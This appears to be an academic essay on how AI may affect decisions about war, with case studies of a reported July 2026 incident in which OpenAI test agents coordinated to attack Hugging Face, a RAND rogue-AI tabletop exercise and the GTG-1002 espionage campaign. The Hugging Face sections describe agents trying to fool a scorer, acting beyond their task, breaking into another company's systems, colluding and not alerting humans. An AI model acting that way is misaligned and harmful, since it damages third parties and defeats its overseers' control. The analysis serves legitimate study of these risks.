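People tend to trust and follow a computer's advice, a habit known as automation bias. Erskine and Miller think language models make it worse, because a fluent answer looks like the product of reflection. They argue that the models only predict which symbol comes next, so they "always make things up", even when the answer is true. That claim is too sweeping for models that developers also train and test for accuracy, but a minister who trusts a model more than its accuracy deserves will make bad decisions whether or not it understands the question.

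Wars are so rare that even an accurate system could mislead a trusting official. Suppose a system flags 90% of the pairs of states that will go to war in the coming year and wrongly flags 1% of the pairs that won't. With about one war a year for every 14,000 pairs, fewer than one warning in 150 would be right. If officials consulted the system only in crises of a kind that lead to war one time in ten, the same error rates would make ten warnings in eleven right. Someone has to know which case applies, and an official used to accepting the output may not ask.

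Governments usually answer this worry by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that nothing happens until a person acts. The United States made that promise for nuclear weapons in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions on nuclear use. Erskine and Miller accept that the promise is sensible but think it isn't enough, since a president can be formally in charge and still do little more than endorse an assessment that nobody in the room can check. Governments have made hardly any such promises outside the nuclear field. The declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 dealt only with weapons systems.

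A government may also use several AI systems. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build or buy its own. Erskine and Miller fear that in a crisis a leader will receive either competing machine assessments or a bland compromise between them. Competing assessments might be better, because they force somebody to ask why the systems differ, but they also let a leader who already wants to fight pick the one that suits him.

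Contributors disagree about whether AI will harm judgement. The philosopher Karina Vold argues that decision support could help commanders narrow down their options and picture the consequences, and could compensate for tiredness and emotion. Yee-Kuang Heng worries about deference, but proposes changing the organisation rather than the model, by training officials, questioning groupthink and restructuring the settings in which they decide. This is a typical second-image remedy. It would still work after a ministry replaced its model, whereas a first-image remedy would require new tests.

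### Less time to deliberate

AI can also shorten the time officials have to decide. Mazarr describes a world in which AI strategists trade dozens of moves a day and human decision-makers may become helpless observers. At 36 moves a day, a cabinet working around the clock would have 40 minutes to consider each one. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, President Kennedy's advisers deliberated in secret for almost a week before he announced a blockade. Kennedy had first leaned towards an air strike and might well have ordered one if he had needed to decide on the first day.

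If an AI system does in an hour the analysis that used to take staff two days, ministers could use the time saved for discussion instead of deciding sooner. Whether they do depends partly on their own government's rules, such as who must be consulted and whether anyone can insist on a delay. It also depends on the enemy, because a government that expects its rival to act within the hour has a reason to act first, however good its procedures are. In that case, the cause of conflict no longer lies only inside the state.

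Few governments seem to have settled such rules. According to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control. Schneider, another expert quoted in the article, had heard senior commanders ask for a system that could analyze wargame results and advise them in a crisis. Payne's and Touchent's results suggest that the advice would depend a lot on which model the commanders used and how they described the situation.

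### Cheaper wars and the democratic peace

AI might also make war more likely by replacing soldiers. Leaders who send machines lose fewer of their own people, so they may meet less resistance at home. This bears on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. The pattern is one of the strongest in the study of war, although democracies have often fought other kinds of state. Waltz's remarks on imperial Germany suggest that he doubted observers could say in advance which states counted as democracies.

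Scholars disagree about why democracies rarely fight each other. One explanation goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1795 that citizens who must fight a war and pay for it will hesitate to start one. Another is that democratic governments are used to settling disputes by compromise and expect the same of each other. Others argue that open debate slows the decision to go to war and leaves time to negotiate, or that a democratic leader's threats and promises are easier to believe because voters may punish a leader who doesn't carry them out. Some scholars attribute the peace to trade instead.

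AI bears most directly on Kant's explanation. It could also weaken the effect of open debate, if a government acts within minutes or relies on a secret assessment that it can't explain to its legislature. AI has no obvious effect on habits of compromise or on trade.

An example with invented numbers shows how AI could change a leader's decision by reducing the domestic losses from a war. A leader values victory at 100, has a 40% chance of winning, and values the expected losses at home in deaths, taxes and public support at 50. The expected value of war is 0.4 × 100 − 50, or minus 10, so the leader stays at peace. If AI cuts the domestic losses to 30, the expected value rises to plus 10 and the war looks worthwhile, even though the dispute and the chance of victory are unchanged. The chance of winning at which the leader would break even falls from 50% to 30%.

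Bad advice could have the same effect as lower costs. If the cost stays at 50 but a leader accepts an AI system's mistaken estimate that the chance of victory is 65%, the war appears to be worth plus 15 when it is really worth minus 10. Outside observers would therefore find it hard to tell whether a leader chose war because of deference to AI advice or because machines had lowered the cost. The first problem calls for better checks on advice, and the second for a way to hold leaders accountable for wars in which few of their own soldiers die.

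The calculation leaves out a good deal, including the enemy's reaction. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, argues that robots let a state kill without risking its own people's lives, so using them doesn't show the enemy how much that state is willing to suffer. He expects the enemy to find out in other ways, by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots, or dragging it out. He sees some of this already in the response to American drone campaigns. In the example, the war becomes a loss again once the domestic cost rises back above 40, but the leader has already started it by then.

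There is little evidence that robots reduce public resistance to war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation at the RAND School of Public Policy, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. But Russia is not a democracy, and a government that can suppress opposition has less need to keep casualties low, so the result is weak evidence about countries where voters can remove a leader.

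Even if the effect is real, it would probably appear first in wars between democracies and weaker non-democracies. Two democracies in a dispute would still trade and be used to compromising, and each would face a state that also had machines. Making war less burdensome might therefore make democracies more warlike overall without ending the peace among them.

### Politics or technology

In *Six ways AI could cause the next big war* (2025), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette and three co-authors say they think all this exaggerates what AI is likely to do. They conclude, "Decisions to start wars are fundamentally about politics, not technology" (quoted in Alex de Waal, *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, World Peace Foundation).

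The calculation above partly supports Burdette and his co-authors. AI changed the cost of war, but the value of 100 that the leader attached to victory came from politics. Most pairs of states have nothing to fight over, which is one reason wars are so rare, and no reduction in cost would lead them to war. AI could tip the decision only where a government already has something to gain by force and is held back by a narrow margin. Nobody has a good estimate of how many disputes are like that. If few are, Burdette and his co-authors are right, but if many are, even a modest fall in cost or a modest error in advice could matter.

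De Waal replies that any risk above zero is cause for alarm, but too many things carry some risk for this to help much in deciding what to do. His better reply is that one can't separate AI from the politics and money of the people who build it. If so, AI may play a part in wars even when their causes are political.

Erskine and Miller provide some evidence for this. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while keeping its ban on weapons, and Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Both companies have also lobbied Washington to let them train models on copyrighted material, arguing that America must keep its edge in AI. Critics of arms manufacturers have long made a similar second-image argument, that groups inside a state encourage rivalry with other states because they profit from it. The evidence shows that AI companies gain from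 military contracts and from talk of a race. Erskine and Miller go further and say that war itself has arguably become part of the business model, but their evidence does not establish this.

### Why military AI depends on institutions

Lindsay has a different reason for doubting that AI will transform decisions on war. He argues that what people call AI is mostly automated prediction, meaning that it fills in missing information. A prediction is useful only when combined with good data and someone's judgement about what matters. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much one minds getting wet. In business, institutions supply both the data and the judgement. Common standards and enforceable contracts produce reliable data, and firms have settled ways of deciding what they want.

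War undermines these conditions. It is rare, so there are few cases to learn from, and the enemy has good reason to behave in ways the data don't cover. People on the same side also disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could write software for it that would be reliable when first used. The designers couldn't know the enemy's weapons and decoys in advance, and the only realistic test would have been a nuclear war.

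Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the military work that most resembles peacetime work, such as logistics and administration. Armed forces that adopt it will need more people to maintain it and argue about what it should do. Paul Scharre, a writer on military AI, similarly told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the real competition between the United States and China is over whose organisational culture can adopt the technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay on nuclear risk, also predicts that psychology and organisational behaviour will matter more than the technology.

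Some of Lindsay's argument has become outdated since 2023. He doubted that machines could handle long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense, but the models in Payne's tournament reasoned at length about strategy, sometimes shrewdly. Even so, a better model doesn't have more past wars to learn from, and it can't settle a cabinet's disagreement about its aims. His argument shows that AI will often give bad advice on whether to fight, but officials would have to notice that the advice was bad before this kept them from using it.

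He adds that AI suits censorship and surveillance, where strong institutions already exist, and so could help authoritarian governments entrench themselves. The democratic peace would then cover fewer pairs of states. This may be a larger second-image effect than anything AI does in a crisis, because it would change which kinds of state exist.

### Evidence that would decide between the views

Wars are too rare for a count of them to show soon how using AI in these decisions affects the risk of war. If the governments in 1,000 pairs of states adopted AI for this purpose, one would expect about 0.7 wars among them in ten years at the usual rate, and 1.4 if AI doubled the risk. That difference could not be distinguished from chance. Even with more wars to count, a simple correlation would be misleading, because governments that expect to fight are also likely to buy more military AI.

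Experiments could test deference much sooner. Paul Lushenko's contribution to the special issue reports an experiment on how an AI system's features affect American officers' trust in it, but trust is an attitude rather than behavior. A more useful test would give officials in a crisis exercise the same mistaken assessment, tell half of them that it came from a machine and half that it came from human staff, and count how often each group overruled it. If both groups overruled it equally often, automation bias would add little to the ordinary problem of bad advice. To test public resistance, researchers could repeat the Russian study in several democracies and vary expected deaths separately from the use of robots, since voters may care about the deaths but not the robots.

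Lesser uses of force are common enough to compare. If Burdette and his co-authors are right, then among governments with similar rivalries and territorial claims, those that use AI should threaten or strike no more often than the rest. If the opposing view is right, the difference should appear in disputes where the arguments for and against fighting were nearly balanced. The most direct evidence would be records of particular decisions, showing what output officials received from a system, how long they had to consider it, and whether they were inclined to fight before they saw it, but historians usually wait decades for such records.

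## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. AI systems planned and carried out this large hostile act themselves, though it was nothing like a war. The attack also left better evidence than most human conflicts do. Less than three weeks later, outside investigators were reading the agents' messages to one another and the reasoning behind them.

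It is hard to locate the cause of a conflict before deciding who acted. Here the actor might be each individual agent, the group the agents formed, or OpenAI, which built and ran them.

### How the attack happened and what the agents wanted

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. However, OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model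 had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw, but the test's creators estimate that the flaw does not allow an attack in 30% to 40% of the programs. Many agents therefore had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on the evening of 8 July a stuck agent left a request for help where others could find it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board.

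The agents soon found an improper way to obtain the answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they put most of their joint effort into finding ways to fool it. Some hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, after one agent had gained access, hundreds dropped their other projects and joined in within hours. Many of the agents, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators, stopped running early the next morning, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

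In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already sure that their task had no proper answer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. An AI model classified the agents' motives and the investigators did not check its work in detail, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

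OpenAI was not using the kind of scorer the agents feared, and any of them could have passed by submitting the improper answer. The attack therefore rested on a false belief about how someone else would react, which is also a common way for human leaders to blunder into war. The agents got this belief from the same published paper on the test, and about 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, so asking another agent for a second opinion was unlikely to correct the mistake.

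### The agents as individuals

The attack initially seems to support a first-image explanation, because the agents differed in what they were willing to do. One recognised the activity on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided for ethical reasons not to delete or restart the company's machines, but kept using its stolen access. Such restraint was rare. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

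Few of the agents on the board seem to have been reluctant to join the attack. The investigators looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined. At most about 50 held back. In all, about 500 of the board's 1,200 agents took no part, but most of the other 450 non-participants probably weren't on the board at the right time. The tens of thousands of agents that never found the board had no attack to join, so their absence isn't evidence of whether they were willing.

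Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether the risk would remain if one agent behaved differently. The answer depends on whether that agent is taken to be one copy of the model or the model itself. Replacing the copy that started the board would probably have changed little, since others had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier. Retraining the model might have changed a great deal if its training had made the copies so ready to help each other cheat. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR had already called for inquiries that would cover this, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

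### What makes a group one agent

A crowd can do great damage without being an actor in its own right. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out what else a group needs to be one. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something that has beliefs and goals and can act on its goals in line with its beliefs. Firms, courts and states can meet this definition as wholes. He regards group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

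List argues that such agents are real, and not just a figure of speech. If the best explanation of a group's behaviour has to treat the group as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one. Economists treat firms as agents, and realists in international relations, including Waltz, do the same with states. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent doesn't help explain what they do. Workers on strike coordinate and share an aim, but they aren't one agent either, because their individual decisions still explain what happens.

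Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the difference with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nobody could say what the group would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead, because it has no way of deciding. A club or company, by contrast, has procedures for pursuing its goals as circumstances change, and its members knowingly play their parts, even if some do so unwillingly. It also has a recognised voice, whether one person or a procedure, that settles what the group wants and believes and enables it to make commitments to others.

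A group that decides every question by majority vote can end up with conflicting views. Suppose three agents each think an attack worthwhile only if their task is impossible and the target holds useful information. The first believes both things, the second believes only that the task is impossible, and the third believes only that the target is useful. Two of the three accept each condition, but two also oppose the attack, so the group believes that both conditions for attacking hold and that it should not attack. Pettit proposes that the group check each vote against earlier ones and reconsider when they conflict. The group may then adopt a view that most of its members reject, which is why List and Pettit think a group can have a mind of its own.

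### The message board as a possible group agent

The agents on the board did better than the beach rescuers at pursuing a goal as circumstances changed. They looked for a general way to fool the scorer and worked on several methods at once. They moved to Hugging Face when that looked promising and returned to OpenAI's systems when it no longer did. But agents built from the same model and given similar tasks might move together even without a group plan, much as commuters take the same detour when a road closes.

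It is also doubtful that the board had beliefs of its own. Agents did correct one another, as when one predicted the time of the next wave of machine restarts and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. But each agent held the important false belief, about the scorer, individually. The agents had no procedure for settling disagreements, so each decided for itself and the difficulty with majority voting could not arise.

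The agents more easily meet the condition that members knowingly go along. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tests, to get information for the others. One hesitated because it had time left, but apparently went ahead after another agent told it to keep its word. Pettit contrasts human members, who choose to play their parts, with ants and bees, which act together more or less mechanically. The agents fall somewhere in between. They wrote out reasons for joining and one refused, but many took up a role with hardly any deliberation.

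No agent on the board was recognised as speaking for the others. One agent with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that could be traced back to it. But it was not a main coordinator of the attack, which other agents led. Decisions depended on which agents happened to be reading the board. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent, a single veto stopped it. Another gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and went ahead when none did. For most of the period, any agent could also post under another's name.

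A group can't make a binding promise if no one can speak for it. If Hugging Face had persuaded one of the coordinators to promise an end to the attack, nothing would have made the other agents stop. This matters for any theory that treats AI as a party to a war with humanity, because such a party would have to make promises on behalf of all its members.

The board doesn't qualify as a group agent, because one can explain the attack without treating it as one. Each agent wanted to pass a test, held a mistaken belief about the scorer, saw others attacking and was inclined to help them. Together they were closer to List's strikers than to a firm. Some agents stayed out, but that alone doesn't rule out group agency. List says that disagreement among members is compatible with it, and a state at war remains one actor even if it contains pacifists.

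Some of the small teams on the board came closer to being a group agent. One had put a single member in charge of a shared file. When the file vanished and that member did not answer, a second agent looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file. The first member later returned, thanked the second agent and left it in charge. If a group agent made of AI systems ever develops, it may well grow out of a team like this, with assigned roles, precedents and a way to replace members who disappear.

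### Cooperation without an enforcer

No higher authority could enforce agreements among the agents, which is Waltz's condition of anarchy, but they cooperated more readily than the hunters in Rousseau's story. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. One explanation is that an agent with an impossible task, unlike a hunter who could leave to catch a hare, could not pass by working alone and so lost little by staying with the group. The copies may also have trusted one another because they were so alike.

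At least one agent acted like the hunter who leaves his post in Rousseau's stag hunt. It was the first to propose a risky way of learning about the scorer, but it called off its own attempt because a mistake might have spoiled its test, and it left the experiment to others. The cooperation may therefore have depended on how many of the tasks were impossible, since agents with impossible tasks had less to lose. It might not last among agents with better prospects on their own.

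### OpenAI as the actor

OpenAI easily meets the conditions for group agency, since it has goals, officers who speak for it and contracts that bind it. Its decisions before the attack also look like those of an organisation with poor procedures. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an internal system to fail, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the system and approved new experiments on 7 July. The message board appeared a day later.

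OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running under reduced safeguards. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

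OpenAI also did not immediately recognise its own part in the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A government facing an unidentified attacker can't count on the party responsible to make contact.

List thinks that people bear responsibility for what an AI system does only if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Nobody at OpenAI knowingly carried out the attack, but people there designed the agents and authorised the tests. Their individual shares of the blame may still add up to less than the harm seems to warrant, which List calls a responsibility gap. His main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200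 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible, and *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) extends this to criminal as well as civil liability.

List would hold the agents themselves responsible only if they understood what they were doing, had control over it, and could judge right from wrong and respond appropriately to that judgement. The agents often noted that the attack was wrong but carried on, so they met only half of the last condition. They also own nothing with which to pay a fine. List proposes allowing autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can bear responsibility or someone else takes over its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his paper, objects that moral agency is too much to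 demand of AI and that existing rules on group responsibility are already enough. The reply seems right about this case, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and could shut them down, which makes it the obvious party to hold liable under ordinary company liability.

Liability is even simpler when only one agent is involved. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Under List's conditions, OpenAI is the one a government could sensibly hold answerable, whatever the government thinks of the agent.

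If OpenAI was the actor, the main cause lies inside the company, as in Waltz's second image, and the remedy is to reform the company. OpenAI's plan includes stronger security, monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and centralised incident response. It also includes changes to training, which are a first-image remedy.

### Competition between developers

Better procedures at OpenAI might not be enough if every developer has a reason to skip precautions. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's Uber case, a more careful engineer could have left the car's emergency brake enabled, but Uber would still have faced pressure from competitors.

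An example with invented numbers shows how competition can lead developers to take a risk that none would take alone. Two developers can each rush a test or take precautions. Rushing saves time worth 4 but carries a 10% chance of an incident that would make the developer lose 60. The expected loss is 6, so a developer without a rival would take precautions. Now suppose that getting ahead of the rival is worth 5 and falling behind means losing 5. If the rival takes precautions, rushing yields 4 + 5 − 6 = 3 and taking precautions yields 0. If the rival rushes, rushing yields 4 − 6 = −2 and taking precautions yields −5. Each developer does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both end up with −2 when they could have had 0.

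An agreement to be careful would help both if each could trust the other to keep it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. This is roughly what the example predicts, since a company can let evaluators in without giving up much of its lead, but would lose more by slowing down while its rivals did not.

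Others reject a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In the example, he would be right if a lead were worth less than 2, because each developer would then choose care without an agreement. Meta's delay shows that a company can sometimes put off a launch, but not that it could do so when a rival was about to overtake it. Opponents can also argue that an agreement would most benefit companies outside it, and that the leading firms might use it to protect their position.

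Liability could change the incentives without an agreement between rivals. If a developer had to pay for the damage to others, an incident would cost it 100 instead of 60, and the expected loss from rushing would be 10. Being careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Although liability holds one company responsible, it would reduce the structural pressure on all of them.

The Hugging Face attack gives only weak support to the structural reading. Investigators of the Uber crash found direct evidence of competitive pressure, but no comparable evidence has emerged about OpenAI's decision to restart its tests two days after the security investigation began. The reduced safeguards also have an innocent explanation, because a test of a model's cyberattack abilities is of little use if safeguards make the model refuse. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies'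 agents have also set up improvised message boards, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. But similar training methods would explain this as well as competition does. Records of why OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, and whether anyone involved mentioned a rival's schedule, would be better evidence than anything available so far.

Even if competition was a cause, the companies were not competing under anarchy in Waltz's sense. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American, and the US government could fine them for rushing or enforce an agreement to slow down. If two American developers are caught in the example's trap, it is partly because their government has not intervened, so the cause looks more like the second image. A race between American and Chinese developers would be different, because no government could enforce an agreement on both sides.

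## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents

A government under attack may have to respond before it knows whether the attacker is a state, a terrorist group or an AI that nobody controls. Security officials use "attribution" to mean finding out who carried out an attack and who is answerable for it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has studied what people with government experience want to do while attribution is uncertain. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND held over two months from spring 2025.

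### Who took part and what they knew

Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The four groups had 50 members in all. Seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, whereas the third had one person from government and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

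In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. The players had to advise the president without being told who was responsible. Their options included taking military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents.

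The second turn was set a week later. The players learned for certain that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They had no known motives and did not communicate.

### One suspect's remedy rules out another's

All four groups spent the first turn discussing who was to blame for the cyberattack, and their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also discourage China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

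The players thought they could not deter China and contain the AI agents at the same time. Deterring China would mean convincing its government that it would lose more than it gained, so the United States would move forces towards Taiwan and treat Chinese messages as possible deception. Containing the agents would mean telling China which networks they had reached and relying on what China reported in return. If Chinese leaders had nothing to do with the attack, they would see an American mobilisation as preparation for war, which is the security dilemma again, and would be unlikely to open their networks to American investigators. If China was responsible but the United States treated the attack as the work of rogue agents, China would gain time and learn how much damage it had done.

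The players wanted China's help against both terrorists and a rogue AI, though these are very different attackers. In the first turn, they therefore mainly had to decide whether China was guilty, and didn't have to settle what kind of actor an AI is.

That changed in the second turn. The players wanted to attack the AI, and their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted an analysis of its psychology so that they could communicate with it. Smith and colleagues write sometimes of one rogue AI agent and sometimes of many. The difference matters because talking to one agent would achieve little if it couldn't commit the others to an agreement, as was true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

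The players still worried about China after clearing it of the attack. They feared that China or another state would exploit the emergency and asked for ways to deter this. The United States would then be warning China off while asking for its help. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear arms throughout much of the Cold War while threatening each other, so this is possible in principle, but it would be hard to arrange in a week.

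### How sure a government would need to be

An example with invented numbers shows how much attribution matters. Suppose that either China or a rogue AI is responsible for the attack, and that the United States can retaliate against China or cooperate with it.

| | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate against China | 10 | −100 |
| Cooperate with China | −20 | 30 |

If p is the chance that an AI carried out the attack, retaliation is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, or 10 − 110p. Cooperation is worth −20(1 − p) + 30p, or 50p − 20. The two are equal when p is 0.1875, so retaliation is the better choice only if a government is more than about 81% sure of China's guilt. The threshold depends on how bad it would be to retaliate against the wrong party. If that outcome were worth −30 instead of −100, the government would have to be only about 67% sure.

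At the 19% threshold, retaliation and cooperation both have an expected value of about minus 11, so a government would do better to find a third option. The players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. If such measures have a value of zero whoever was responsible, they are better than both retaliation and cooperation when the chance that an AI did it is between about 9% and 40%.

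These measures also give investigators time. At the 19% threshold, a government that waited until it was certain and then chose the better response could expect about plus 14, less the damage from any further attacks. But the players feared further attacks, and said that uncertainty about whether more were coming would make them favour more aggressive responses. Such responses are dangerous when the government may have the wrong suspect. Better defences would make waiting less damaging, even if they didn't help identify the attacker.

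### Limits of the exercise

Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view. They changed the scenario slightly between runs and drew the main issues from notes of the discussions. They plan to judge which policies are best only after many more runs, including some in which players can identify the attacker quickly. They emphasised loss of control over AI because people often describe the potential harm as very large, while acknowledging that nobody knows how it would come about.

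The researchers report which response the players attached to each suspect, but not how many players preferred each response or what each group finally advised in the first turn. The exercise therefore can't show how often real officials would retaliate by mistake. It also moves straight from no attribution to certainty, skipping the stage that officials would probably face for longest, when the evidence points to one suspect but isn't conclusive.

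The players may have been unusually ready to suspect an AI. The exercise belonged to a series about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a person can), and RAND had chosen many of the players for their work on AI policy. A real committee used to attacks by foreign governments might initially think an AI was much less likely to be responsible, and retaliate sooner. RAND could test this by giving the same first turn to officials who thought they were attending an ordinary cyberattack exercise. RAND should be able to find enough officials, because later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France had 15 to 20 senior officials in each session (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

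### GTG-1002, an attack by people and AI together

The exercise treated a state and a rogue AI as separate suspects, but an attack can involve both a state and AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. The attackers, whom Anthropic named GTG-1002, manipulated its Claude model into spying on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025).

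SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the AI automated 80% to 90% of the operation, from exploring the targets' systems to preparing stolen data for removal. But according to Piscitello's summary of Anthropic's findings in *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, human operators assigned the tasks to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which then needed little direction.

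Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025) calls the hackers only "alleged" Chinese state-sponsored actors. Although Anthropic was well placed to see what the attackers did with its model, linking them to a government requires other evidence, and Anthropic isn't a neutral party when attackers have misused its own product. "State-sponsored" also leaves open whether a government ordered the campaign, paid for it or merely tolerated it, which would justify different responses.

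If the attribution is right, GTG-1002 belongs with attacks by states, however much of the work the AI did. The campaign would not have happened without its operators, who could have replaced Claude with another model or more people. They could also have stopped the campaign, so pressure on their government had some chance of working. Whether deterrence is possible therefore depends less on how much of the work an AI does than on whether anyone who can be deterred is still able to call off the attack.

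RAND's players wanted a reliable way to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner. In this case, that would have led them to an American company, Anthropic, which built and ran the model. Investigators would also have needed to know who was instructing it.

A harder case would be an agent that a state launched and then lost control of. The state would be responsible for the attack but unable to end it, though its engineers might know best how to stop the agent. If the victim retaliated immediately, it could lose their help, so it might do better to contain the agent first and demand compensation later. The players seem to have recognised the problem, since they wanted a way to tell accidental attacks from intentional ones.

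### The US–China channel for AI incidents

All four groups wanted to set up a back channel to China on rogue AI before a crisis. American officials had already raised the danger at talks in Switzerland in 2024, but Chinese delegates dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China tended to regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Interest revived in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

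Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then led preparatory talks for the United States. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that, before President Xi's September visit to Washington, Bessent said the two sides had discussed out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Those are two of the three suspects in RAND's exercise. The third suspect is the other government, and that possibility is the hardest to discuss with it.

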